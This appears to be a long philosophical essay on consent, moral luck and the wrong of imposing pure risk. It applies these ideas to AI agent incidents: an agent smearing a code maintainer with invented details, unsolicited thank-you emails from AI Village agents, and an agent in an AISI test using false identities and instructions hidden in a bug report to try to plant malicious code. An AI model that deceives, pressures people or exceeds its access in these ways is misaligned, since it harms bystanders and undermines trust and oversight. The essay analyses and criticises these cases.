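Most people who say they are fine are not Stoic sages, and they may mean different things by it. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car without asking and returns it with a full tank. When he tells her, she says, "It's fine."

She may mean that she lost nothing, because she was asleep the whole time. If so, she is saying that he didn't harm her, but he could still have wronged her unless wronging someone requires harming them.

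Or she may mean that she had already told him to take the car whenever he liked, in which case he never wronged her, because he had her consent. Consent has this effect only if it comes before or during the act, from someone who understands what she is agreeing to and is free to refuse. If she says afterwards that she would have agreed, that may be true, and it makes what he did less serious. But he didn't know it when he drove off, and he gave her no chance to refuse.

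A target may be calm because she has forgiven the act, which makes sense only if there is something to forgive. Suppose a friend misses lunch with you because he is driving his mother to hospital after she has had a heart attack. Frick, in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, cites the philosopher Julia Driver's observation that if you told this friend "I forgive you", he would have to treat it as a joke. So a target who sincerely forgives an act agrees that it was a wrong. Her forgiveness ends her resentment and may repair her relationship with whoever wronged her, but it doesn't make the act permissible.

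Finally, she may not want to make a fuss, perhaps because she likes him or has a train to catch. She then keeps her grievance and could raise it next week. She could also waive what he owes her by telling him not to bother with an apology. A waiver given afterwards ends his duty to make amends, much as a lender can cancel an overdue debt, but he still took the car without permission.

Of these, only consent removes the wrong. If her husband missed a hospital appointment because the car was gone, she can't consent, forgive or let the matter drop on his behalf.

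Shambaugh said only that he could handle a blog post, which is neither consent nor forgiveness. Anyone who reviews code in public accepts some angry disagreement, so he had arguably consented to a rude reply, but hardly to invented details about himself. He stayed calm but still pursued his complaint in a series of long posts.

Frick's test for whether an act wrongs someone doesn't depend on that person's feelings. The act wrongs them if they had a right against it and could permissibly and rationally have refused to allow it. Frick uses Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker owes the owner for the furniture but hasn't wronged him, since the owner would have been obliged to let the hiker in. Shambaugh had no obligation to let an agent publish falsehoods about him. If he had a right against their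 publication, then publishing them wronged him by Frick's test, however funny he found them.

### When calm is weak evidence

People also adjust to what they have learned to expect. The economist Amartya Sen, in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), discussed a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, and Sen thought they reported less illness because they had come to regard their condition as normal.

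Philosophers call such attitudes adaptive preferences. Martha Nussbaum gives a related example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for much of her life, while men doing the same job moved on to better-paid work that was closed to women. She didn't complain, and seems not to have thought this unjust. Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction can't be the measure of how well others treat them.

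Thomas Hill's essay *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) is about people who misunderstand their rights rather than their well-being. His best-known example is a wife who defers to her husband about her clothes, her friends and where they live, because she believes that serving him is a woman's proper role. She is happy and would say she consents. But Hill argues that consent frees other people from their duties only if it is given autonomously, and hers rests on a belief that she counts for less than her husband. If she knew she was his equal and still deferred to him, because she loved him or didn't care about clothes, Hill would not call her servile.

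These examples give us much more reason to doubt what some calm targets say than what others say. A customer-support worker who deals with abusive messages all day, some of them from AI agents, may say that it is just part of the job. She may have stopped noticing how bad the treatment is, like Sen's widows, or she may think that someone in her position has no right to object. Shambaugh shows little sign of either. He knew what the agent had done, called it an attack and said what he wanted done about it. He was hard to upset partly because of his role, but he hadn't lowered his standards for how he should be treated.

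But if outsiders treat a competent adult's calm as a symptom, nothing she says can count against them, because they can take every denial as further proof that she has adapted. Disabled people who say that their lives are good often meet this disbelief, and many find it insulting. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preferences but warns against treating the people it describes as unable to think for themselves. A woman who puts up with one injustice may have reasoned that this protects something she values more. Khader thinks that outsiders who suspect a harmful adaptation should work the matter out with the person concerned, not overrule her.

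We can respect a person's judgment of how she was treated without agreeing with all of it, though. She knows best how an act felt, and she decides whether to forgive it or demand an apology. But her judgment doesn't settle whether the details in a post were invented, or whether people owe one another the truth. A friend can tell her "I think they treated you badly" without overriding her, because she can reject his opinion. He would be overriding her if he demanded an apology in her name after she had asked him to leave it alone.

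### What it costs to stay calm

A target's calm can easily hide the work behind it. Before the attack, Shambaugh had tried a coding agent on his own computer, followed OpenClaw's spread and thought carefully about what he published under his real name. On the day the post appeared, he spent hours on a reply, hoping to "smother the reputational poisoning with the truth". Over the following days he asked for help analysing the agent's activity, and built a fuller record of it using a method a volunteer had sent him. He also asked several AI chatbots to research his case, to see what they would tell others about him. He thought all this had worked, "for now".

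The attack caused the hours he spent writing and investigating. Those hours are a harm, even if he found some of the work interesting, because he hadn't chosen to spend his week that way. The attack didn't cause his earlier precautions, such as freezing his credit reports, which also protect people from ordinary fraud. But if attacks like this became common, volunteers would start taking such precautions because of them, and the effort of preparing would then be a harm caused by the attacks too.

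People whose calm takes time and effort clearly gain when others stop committing injustices against them, though Seneca thought the wise gain nothing because they can't suffer from injustice. Suppose the residents of a street tolerate a man who dumps rubbish on one lawn because its owner is strong, cheerful and always clears it up by evening. She has fewer complaints than her neighbours would have, but only because she does the work. By tolerating him, the residents in effect give him permission to use up her afternoons and a reason to keep choosing her lawn.

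It can still be fair to treat hardy people differently. If a project can pay for one hour of legal advice and two volunteers are under attack, it should probably help the one who can't sleep. Some roles also come with more exposure. A politician accepts a good deal of mockery that a private citizen doesn't. But deciding whom to help first is different from deciding what others may do to them, and the volunteer who goes without the advice has the same claim not to be smeared. An unpaid maintainer has accepted much less exposure than a politician, and only to criticism of his decisions about code.

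### Whether the outcome makes a wrong graver

The same attack might have left another maintainer unable to work for a month. Whether that would have made the attack a worse wrong is an instance of the problem of moral luck. In Frick's version of Thomas Nagel's standard example, Lara and Ursula drive home equally drunk, each with a 2% chance of killing someone. Lara gets home safely, but Ursula kills a child.

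Most people would feel very differently about the two women and would expect Ursula to feel far worse about herself. Some philosophers conclude that she is more to blame. Others object that people should answer only for what they control, and the two drivers did not differ in anything they controlled. Susan Wolf holds that equal fault deserves equal blame, and Judith Jarvis Thomson points out that Ursula's accident gives nobody a stronger reason to think her a bad person. Seneca takes the same side in his remark about the brigand's sword.

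Frick tries to keep what is right in both positions by separating how badly an agent behaved from how seriously she wronged someone. Lara and Ursula behaved equally badly, because that depends on the risk each took and her indifference to it. But Ursula committed a much graver wrong, because the seriousness of a wrong depends on what actually happened to the person wronged. Frick then adds Rita, who is so drunk that her chance of killing someone is 40%, but who hits nobody. If people could resent only an agent's attitude, the parents of a child Rita narrowly missed would have more to resent than the parents of the child Ursula killed, which Frick finds incredible.

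Someone who rejects moral luck could reply that the bereaved parents feel more grief without having a greater grievance, and that people who feel both find them hard to tell apart. That may explain part of the difference. But a driver who has killed a child owes the parents things that a driver who missed one doesn't, such as being ready to face them for the rest of her life, and this is hard to explain unless she wronged them more. Frick's distinction is also useful because people who disagree about blame can all accept it.

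On this view, the operator of an agent like MJ Rathbun can't cite the target's good humour as evidence that he was careful, because he would have acted with the same care, or lack of it, if the target had been fragile. The target's calm can make the wrong less serious, but only by reducing the part that consists of distress. If Shambaugh had a right not to have invented details published about him, the agent fully violated that right when the post went up.

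Judging a wrong's gravity by its outcome is awkward when the target is responsible for the good outcome. Suppose a man shoots a shopkeeper who is wearing a bulletproof vest, and she walks away with a bruise. He has wronged her less gravely than if he had killed her, but she deserves the credit for that because she bought and wore the vest. Outcomes can also take years to appear. An employer might find the post about Shambaugh long after Shambaugh has stopped thinking about it, so any estimate of its gravity made in 2026 is provisional.

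### Thank-you notes from AI Village

If a target's calm doesn't settle whether he was wronged, his fury may not either. AI Village, a project by the non-profit Sage, provided a test in December 2025. In the project, AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue a goal together, largely unsupervised. In the week of Christmas the goal was to perform as many acts of kindness as possible, and the instructions said that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), whose narrative is an AI-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors.

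One email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, 2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the public record of a code change and wrote him six admiring paragraphs. Pike replied in public, with a good deal of swearing, that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, answered "Stop". Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, received a similar email signed by Claude Haiku 4.5. He published a sarcastic thank-you letter to the AI industry, *Thanks AI!*, in which he objected to praise that expressed "an emotion unfelt". But Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-caning business, replied warmly to the agents.

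Distress isn't enough to make an act a wrong, because people can be furious about things that others have every right to do. A man may rage for a week because his neighbour painted her front door green. His distress is a real harm, but she owed him no say over the colour. So we can't conclude from distress alone that the agents or their operators wronged Pike but not Blake. Whether they wronged Pike depends on what Pike could claim from the people who ran the agents.

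The email to Pike disclosed that it came from an AI system, so deception is not the answer. Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, thought the emails had wasted very little time, and for any single recipient, including Pike, he was surely right. Much of Pike's anger was about the AI industry's spending and its effect on the planet, for which Sage bears little responsibility. In a Hacker News thread that frontpage mirrors, one commenter said they had received more meaningless messages from relatives. Another said that the emails contained no request and that naming and shaming the staff was out of proportion.

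Willison had a better objection, that the experiment took up the time of people who had nothing to do with it. A fan who writes to Pike has decided that the letter is worth a minute of his day, but nobody at Sage had decided that about Pike or any of the hundreds of others, and the agents were collecting expressions of gratitude to meet a target. The operators had also had some warning. Earlier that autumn, their agents had sent about 300 emails, most containing errors, to charities and games journalists, and Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have stepped in then.

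This supports a small complaint at most, and as far as anyone knows, Blake has the same complaint as Pike, since nobody asked her whether she wanted to take part in the experiment either. She happened to like the result, so she has no reason to pursue it, just as the neighbour may not care about her car. If the emails wronged nobody, that is because strangers are allowed to send one another polite letters, and this applies equally to the letters that made their recipients furious.

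The angry replies did matter for later emails. Once van Rossum had said "Stop", any further email would clearly have wronged him, because he had withdrawn whatever permission a stranger has to write. The objections from several people also gave the operators good evidence that recipients didn't see these messages as kind. The next day, the operators told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

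Pike was angrier than Shambaugh but had less to complain about. Pike was furious about a thank-you note, while Shambaugh was partly amused by an attempt to ruin his reputation. Willison, who wrote about both cases, called the attack on Shambaugh "significantly worse" because AI Village had not been publicly attacking anyone's reputation to get its code approved.

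## Is it a wrong to expose someone to a risk if the harm never comes?

During AISI's tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Unlike Sage's thank-you emails, the code might have done a lot of damage, but people spotted it and the attempt failed. The agent's lies may have wronged the people who read them, whatever happened next. But if the code itself wronged anyone, it must have done so by putting them at risk, because it did no damage.

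Philosophers test this question on pure risks, in which the harm never comes and the person exposed never finds out. If the risking was wrong in such a case, neither injury nor later distress can explain why. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman who plays Russian roulette with the gun pointed at her sleeping housemate. No bullet fires, and she never does it again. If she confesses in the morning, the housemate may be frightened for weeks, but the fear comes from learning about the act. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of work by the legal philosopher John Oberdiek, also restricts the question to pure risks.

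### Chances on the evidence and chances on the facts

A risk is a chance of harm, and "chance" can mean two things. The evidence-based chance is how likely the harm is given what a reasonable person in the actor's position would know at the time. For a revolver with one bullet in six chambers, the evidence-based chance of a shot is one in six. The fact-based chance is how likely the harm is given everything that is true, known or not. Once the cylinder has stopped with an empty chamber under the hammer, the fact-based chance of a shot is zero.

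If earlier events determine everything that happens, then a failed attempt never had a chance of succeeding. The maintainer's habits and the student's warning, for example, meant the code was always going to be refused. An operator allowed to count only fact-based risk could therefore say after any lucky escape that nobody had been in danger.

Evidence-based risk is a problem for the view that risk is itself a harm. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* starts with a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian, who never notices. Rowe allows that the driver plausibly wrongs him, and asks whether the risk also harms him. In another case, Beth fires a revolver at Adam, reasonably believing that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, when in fact it holds a blank. The one-in-six chance exists only in Beth's mind, and Rowe doubts that her belief can set back Adam's interests.

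He doesn't think fact-based risk can harm Adam either. Suppose Beth connects a gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, so that it shoots Adam if number 13 comes up. A perfect predictor, who knows all the causes at work, sees that it won't. Someone looking after Adam's interests who heard this would pay nothing to have the machine switched off. Stefánsson answers, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, that the real chance is the best judgement anyone could make from the facts. So if a perfect predictor is possible, Adam was never at risk, and if not, he was at risk whatever anyone believed. This is consistent, but it makes how Adam fares depend on whether a certain kind of predictor is possible, which seems to have little to do with him.

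Some writers measure the fact-based chance by how often similar acts cause harm. The result then depends on which acts count as similar. In an example from another Jotwell review, a railway employee pushes a passenger onto a train. The push is very unlikely to injure somebody far down the platform, unless it is described as pushing a man who is carrying dynamite. *Risk, Death and Harm* (Adler, 2003) argues that imposing a risk in this frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

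The evidence-based chance is the better measure for judging conduct, because nobody can act on facts they have no means of knowing. But the facts still affect who has a complaint. A builder who throws a brick off a roof without looking acts badly even if the street is empty, though in that case he has wronged nobody in particular. If the brick lands just behind a woman walking past, she can complain that he could have killed her, even though the exact angle of his throw meant that it was always going to miss.

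### Whether the risk itself is a harm

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, uses "Harm View" for the claim that imposing a pure risk is wrong because risk is itself harmful. Bowen points out that harm already helps to explain when the state may restrict people's conduct, how strong a right is and how much force someone may use in defence. If the Harm View were true, the same explanations would also cover the housemate with the revolver.

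The best-known defence is Claire Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003). She argues that people want not to be at risk, so on the desire view of well-being, the roulette leaves even the sleeping housemate worse off.

Stephen Perry objects that people can prefer almost anything, including danger, but a defender of the desire view can accept that a risk doesn't harm someone who has no objection to it. Bowen's objection is better. He borrows the case of Dan, who wants it to snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan doesn't go, so the snow does him no good. Most people likewise want to avoid risk only as a means of avoiding injury, so a risk that injures nobody frustrates no desire that matters in itself. Perhaps a few people hate being at risk for its own sake, but then the roulette would harm them and not their neighbours, even though the shooter seems to treat them all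 equally badly.

Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, holds that only setbacks to core interests count as harm. On his view, not being injured is a core interest, but not being put at risk of injury matters only because injury does, so a risk on its own harms nobody. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, objects that Perry simply assumes no core interest is at stake, even though the person at risk may have lost something other than her safety.

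According to Oberdiek, a person exposed to a risk loses some of her freedom. Someone who hides a trap in a field takes away the option of stepping there safely, even from walkers who never come near it. Enough traps would leave a person with nowhere safe to step. If a bullet passes just to the left of your head, a step to the left would have killed you, so for that moment you had fewer safe options than you thought. This account explains how a person can lose something without learning of the risk or changing any plans, a case that most other versions of the Harm View cannot explain.

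Oberdiek's account has more trouble with people who weren't going to choose anything. The sleeping housemate had no safe options to lose while the gun was pointed at her. Placani imagines someone firing at a person in a coma, and Bowen adds babies, who don't yet make autonomous choices. Shooting at them is no better than shooting at a walker. Even in the walker's case, Placani thinks Oberdiek has misidentified what makes the act wrong. A woman who survives an attempted murder doesn't mainly object to having lost a safe option.

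Every version of the Harm View faces a further problem. Suppose a man exposes one victim to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance of the same shock, and both get it. If risk is a harm, the first victim has suffered more harm in total because her risk was larger, which is hard to believe. Finkelstein and Placani reply that the harm of the risk is absorbed into the harm of the shock when it comes. Bowen gives an example in which the shock is a harm of 100 and the risks are harms of 50 and 25. With absorption, both victims end at 100, so the same shock makes the first victim worse off by only 50 and the second by 75. Placani compares the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant, but the comparison doesn't explain why the shock should add less harm for the victim who faced the larger risk.

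The Harm View therefore looks like the weakest explanation of what the shooter did wrong. This is awkward for a strict harm theorist, who must either accept that explanation or say that the sleeping housemate has no grounds for complaint.

### Disrespect, and a right against risk

Placani thinks that a risk sets back a person's interest in dignity when someone deliberately increases the chance of harm because they want the harm to happen. In her example, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, but a car blocks the view and she gives up. Placani holds that the daughter has still treated her mother as less than a moral equal by making her a target. The same is true of the person in the coma.

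Bowen replies that this explanation is backwards. He argues that exposing the mother to death is disrespectful because the daughter already had a duty to her not to do it, so the disrespect can't explain the duty. He also finds it odd to count the risk from a falling brick as harmful but not the risk from a falling tree, when both can do equal harm. This second objection is a reason not to call the risk a harm, but it doesn't count against calling it a wrong, since trees have no duties. Placani's account is convincing for attackers but less helpful when someone is endangered by carelessness, a case she leaves open.

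David McCarthy proposes more simply that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and that the shooter in Russian roulette violates it. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) lists signs that Russian roulette violates a right: no amount of fun could justify it, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could fairly punish it.

### The paralysis objection

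Every time a man makes toast, there is a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, that his toaster will start a fire that kills his neighbour. If she has a right not to be exposed to any risk, he violates it each time. Driving to work and lighting a stove also put others at risk, so such a right seems to forbid everyday activities.

McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes her right but argues that it can still be permissible, because rights can be outweighed. For example, if you will die without a drug that belongs to someone else, you may take it, even though you infringe the owner's right. Smith finds this unconvincing for toast, because wanting breakfast is a much weaker reason than saving a life, and a right that such a weak reason can outweigh isn't worth much.

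Limiting the right to risks above a threshold of, say, one in 500,000 is the obvious repair, but it has two problems. A man could pick one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and fire it at his neighbour's head without violating her rights, because the chance of killing her is one in 600,000. A threshold also favours spreading a risk over more people, even when that makes it more likely that someone is harmed. In an example of McCarthy's, someone can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of poisoning each of a million people. If the threshold falls between those figures, only dumping it in the pond violates a right, though dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of poisoning somebody.

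McCarthy says toast and roulette differ because the roulette player intends to impose the risk. In Smith's variation, the man's toaster is broken, and a stranger offers him toast if he plays a round with the 100,000 revolvers. The man wants only breakfast, but playing is still hardly any better.

Smith himself argues that a risk can be high in a sense unrelated to probability. If the gun goes off, nobody needs a special explanation, because the bullet had to be somewhere, but if the toast kills the neighbour, people will want to know about the wiring and why nobody raised the alarm. He proposes a right against acts that could lead to harm without anything abnormal happening. He doesn't claim to fully explain why this difference should matter, but he suggests a link with responsibility. When harm comes only through some strange further event, part of it is beyond the actor's control.

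Bowen's version of the interest theory, which is based on what could easily have happened, gives people a similar right. He uses Timothy Williamson's example of two balls, one at the bottom of a hole and the other balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither has moved, but a slight breeze would knock down the second. The roulette player puts her housemate in a position like that of the second ball, whereas the man with the toaster leaves his neighbour about as safe as she was. Both proposals require a judgement about what counts as normal or could easily happen, and people will disagree about that in new situations. Even so, both distinguish the toaster case from the roulette case better than a numerical measure of risk does.

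Another reply appeals to fairness. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher suggested that people may expose one another to roughly equal risks, as drivers do, or neighbours who both own toasters, and that a risk becomes objectionable when someone imposes much more than he bears. But equality isn't enough, since two housemates who secretly played Russian roulette on each other every night would be equally exposed and would still wrong each other. Driving is different because nearly everyone gains from living where people may drive. Anyone who defends this reply therefore has to include the benefits, and explain how they count for someone who gains little and risks a lot.

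### What each person could accept

Scanlon's contractualism offers a way of doing this. It holds that an act is wrong if principles nobody could reasonably reject forbid it, and it compares the objections of single people instead of adding up small ones. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker suffering agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The station should cut the signal, because however many million viewers are annoyed, none of them has an objection as strong as his.

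Banning toast would inconvenience everyone a little every day and barely reduce anyone's risk of death. But without a ban, a toaster will eventually kill someone, and that person's objection looks far stronger than anyone's wish for toast. Contractualists therefore have to decide whether to judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view) or by the complaints of those who end up worst off (the *ex post* view). *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a dilemma. Judging by actual outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging only by prospects may turn contractualism into the cost-benefit analysis it was meant to replace.

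Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the first option. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about a thousand will probably die. Suppose life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. The expected value for each child is then 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Every parent who cared only about her own child would choose the second. Frick concludes that this choice is justifiable to each child, including those who die, because it gave each of them the best prospects. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome has to choose the first vaccine.

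Rüger replies with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of heavy glass. You must let him fire either at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 others, whose occupants will survive with permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's prospects are about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the rest. Judging by prospects, you should let him shoot at the ordinary box, which kills Zeta. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should justify letting her die.

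Steuwer thinks the mistake is to decide whose objection counts by what people happen to know, rather than by the facts. He would count the objection of a person whose fate the facts already settle, even if nobody can name that person. On this view, Zeta has a full-strength complaint behind the painted glass, because she is certain to die if the villain fires at her box. If a truly random device were going to pick the victim later, nobody would yet have such a complaint.

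Frick, who defends *ex ante* contractualism, thinks rescuing one trapped miner takes priority over safety work that would cut the risk of death for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%, though the work would save two lives on average. He concedes that this view goes too far if there are a thousand future miners and the work would save twenty lives on average, and he would then let other moral principles override contractualism. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualism also can't explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice should get reasonable compensation. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

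Judging by prospects has an advantage when nobody ends up hurt, because everyone who was exposed had worse prospects for a time and so has a complaint, however small. If only people who end up hurt can complain, nobody has a complaint about a risk that harms no one. *Ex post* contractualists can still condemn the act, since most of them count a possible victim's objection but discount it by the chance that there will be a victim, though it is less clear that they can say whom the act wronged.

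### Who was at risk in the AI Security Institute incident

There were at least two risks. AISI took one when it started the runs, and the agent created another when it targeted particular people.

The people most directly exposed were the maintainers of the project, which SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies as myNetwork. According to AISI's technical report, the agent emailed both of them under invented names and sent five file transfers. It also hid instructions in a bug report for somebody's AI coding tool to follow. A suspicious outsider ran the malicious code in an isolated environment built for such code, and the agent briefly had access to that person's system. If the maintainer had approved the change, everyone who later installed the software would have been exposed too.

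By Smith's test and Bowen's, the risk the agent created is much closer to the revolver case than to the toaster case. Once the code and the emails were out, an attack needed only a tired or trusting human to succeed, and nobody would have asked how it could happen. The risk also fits Placani's description of making someone a target, provided that the agent can have intentions and understood that the people were real, but neither is certain. The agent seems to have picked the project by mistake, believing that it was connected with the challenge. If it thought it was in a game, it may have meant no one any harm, but the maintainers faced the same risk.

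AISI didn't intend for anyone to be attacked, so the case against it depends on what it should have known. It had given the agents open internet access, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they mustn't do online. AISI wrote that it had judged this trade-off acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It hadn't expected agents to use their access against real people. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the set-up, but he was reading the report in August and already knew the result. People who point out that agents overstepped in about one run in twelve are also relying on hindsight, since AISI couldn't have known that figure in advance.

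The tester knew that it was giving models built to act on their own a hard hacking task and internet access. It also used finer controls on network access in all its other evaluations, so it was familiar with the precaution. This is strong evidence that a reasonable tester would have done more, even if it thought an attack was unlikely.

The contractualist comparison supports the same conclusion. Everyone, including the maintainers, benefits when a public body finds out what AI models can do before criminals use them, so the maintainers would have a poor case for rejecting a principle that allows such tests. But AISI says it can restrict what agents can reach while keeping its tests realistic, and can monitor the agents live. Allowing open access without live monitoring instead saved AISI some trouble but exposed strangers to attack, with no extra benefit to the maintainers. They could reasonably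 reject a principle that allowed this.

Maintainers who invite strangers to contribute code don't give anyone permission to send them malware. AISI might answer that these maintainers already accept the risk of bad code, but they accept it much as shopkeepers accept that some customers will steal. They expect some bad code to arrive, which is a reason for them to check contributions.

AISI found no harm, so it has no losses to make good. That is consistent with its statement that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". On Bowen's account, what matters is how easily things could have turned out otherwise. AISI didn't attach a probability to "narrow", and other reviewers or users might have caught the code later. But the outsider's precaution is a clear example of a narrow margin, because on an ordinary laptop the same few minutes of access would have reached somebody's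 real files.

AISI had little to gain by calling the margin narrow, which makes the admission more credible. On the evidence it has published, AISI probably wronged the maintainers by exposing them to a risk it could have reduced with modest effort, and did so before the agent had written to either of them. The finding of no harm makes that wrong less serious but doesn't remove it. People exposed to a pure risk can't ask for an explanation of something they have never heard of, so AISI also owed them an account of what had happened. It worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had dealt with, and contacted others who were affected.

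## Who else is hurt or wronged when the target is not?

If the maintainer had approved the code that AISI's agent submitted, most of the people at risk would have been people who updated some software and had never heard of the maintainer, the agent or AISI. They are third parties, meaning people other than the target whom an action reaches, misleads or endangers. The target's calm is very weak evidence of how they fare.

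An act can affect third parties in at least six ways. Readers may believe a false claim, and people close to the target may share in the losses. Users may depend on something the target protects. An attack may disparage a whole group the target belongs to. Witnesses may decide to keep quiet in future, and later targets may face the same treatment and be less able to cope. Some of these effects have happened, while others are forecasts.

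### Readers, and the Ars Technica error

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. This is a rough estimate, because he was the person under attack and saw only the views of people who chose to comment. He wrote that support for the agent generally appeared where someone had linked directly to its blog, and not where people had read his own post or the full discussion of the code. The account readers saw first may have swayed them, or the people who linked to the agent's blog may have attracted an audience that already sympathised with it.

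Readers could also side with the agent without believing the details it invented. One commenter under Shambaugh's post called the agents victims and thought he should have rejected the code for its technical faults, not because of who had submitted it. Someone who knew all the facts could hold that view. Only the readers who accepted the invented details as true have a complaint, and nobody knows how many did.

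Correcting such readers may not undo all the damage. In experiments published as *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson gave people false negative information about a politician and then corrected it. They accepted the correction but still thought less of the politician than people who had never read the falsehood.

Two days after the agent's post, the technology site Ars Technica misled readers in a different way by publishing the article that attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the Ars Technica article, said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase of Shambaugh's post for the real text. The false quotations were bland. In one, Shambaugh supposedly made the harmless point that communities of volunteers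 would need new tools and norms.

404 Media reports that the site withdrew the article the same day, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says it did so two days later. In Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), the editor called the episode "a serious failure of our standards". He apologised to the site's readers as well as to Shambaugh. The site later fired Edwards.

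MJ Rathbun isn't to blame for this error, which a journalist made with an ordinary chatbot. But the error shows how a false account can reach people who never looked at the original attack. The retraction then led some of them to conclude that the story of the attack itself was unsound, so Shambaugh asked the site to state exactly why it had withdrawn the article. He still saw the affair as an example of accountability working, because a named journalist took responsibility and more than 1,300 people commenting on the site's statement knew whom to be unhappy with.

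### Families, users and groups

There seems to be no documented case from 2026 in which an AI agent's attack hurt its target's family or friends while leaving the target unmoved. Shambaugh asked what would happen if someone's loved ones received a false accusation and an incriminating AI-generated picture. The target might know at once that the picture was fake, but a partner or parent might spend a terrible week wondering whether it was real.

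ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that an AI model filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented tip about a real unsolved killing, writing, "I may have information regarding this case." IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) adds that the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, that Anthropic was running an internal test, and that the message went to spam and never reached investigators. The police still criticised Anthropic's safeguards and its delay in telling them. If detectives had taken the tip seriously, they might have raised the hopes of the victim's relatives or questioned an innocent person, though there is no sign that either happened.

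Users who depend on the target are easier to identify. In the AISI incident, they were the people who would have installed the malicious code, though none seems to have been harmed. Matplotlib's users had less at stake, since MJ Rathbun's code wasn't malicious. The maintainers later decided that its speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having. But a maintainer who accepts code to stop a smear is no longer judging whether the code is safe, and the next contribution might be worse.

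The rejected request also affected beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than it would have taken him to make the change, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. If an agent does the task instead, that effort doesn't help the community.

The clearest example of an AI system disparaging a group is from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Its developer, xAI, apologised. Grok was answering users' posts, so it was acting less independently than MJ Rathbun, but Jewish users who had taken no part in those conversations could still read what it said about Jews. MJ Rathbun's post instead disparaged "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" for a role they have taken on. Maintainers can find that unfair, but it doesn't suggest that they are less than equal members of society.

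### Witnesses and later targets

Nobody has shown that anyone stopped speaking publicly after seeing the attack on Shambaugh. Many comments on his blog were supportive. One reader wrote that they would be "spiraling" if it had happened to them, and another that they would be extremely stressed. But people who decide to avoid public attention don't usually announce it in a comment, so surveys are a better source.

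The surveys that asked most directly about witnesses are several years old and mostly concern harassment by people. In a January 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,248 American adults, 27% said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed online, and 13% said they had stopped using an online service for that reason. In the same year, GitHub surveyed about 5,500 people involved in open-source software. Half had witnessed a negative interaction between users, while 18% had experienced one themselves. Among those who had experienced or witnessed such behaviour, 21% said they had stopped contributing to a project because of it.

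These figures suggest that an attack can drive away people other than its target. But they rely on people's own explanations of their behaviour, and GitHub's figure combines targets with witnesses. They also don't measure whether an attack by a machine frightens onlookers less, because it seems absurd, or more, because another agent could do the same to them.

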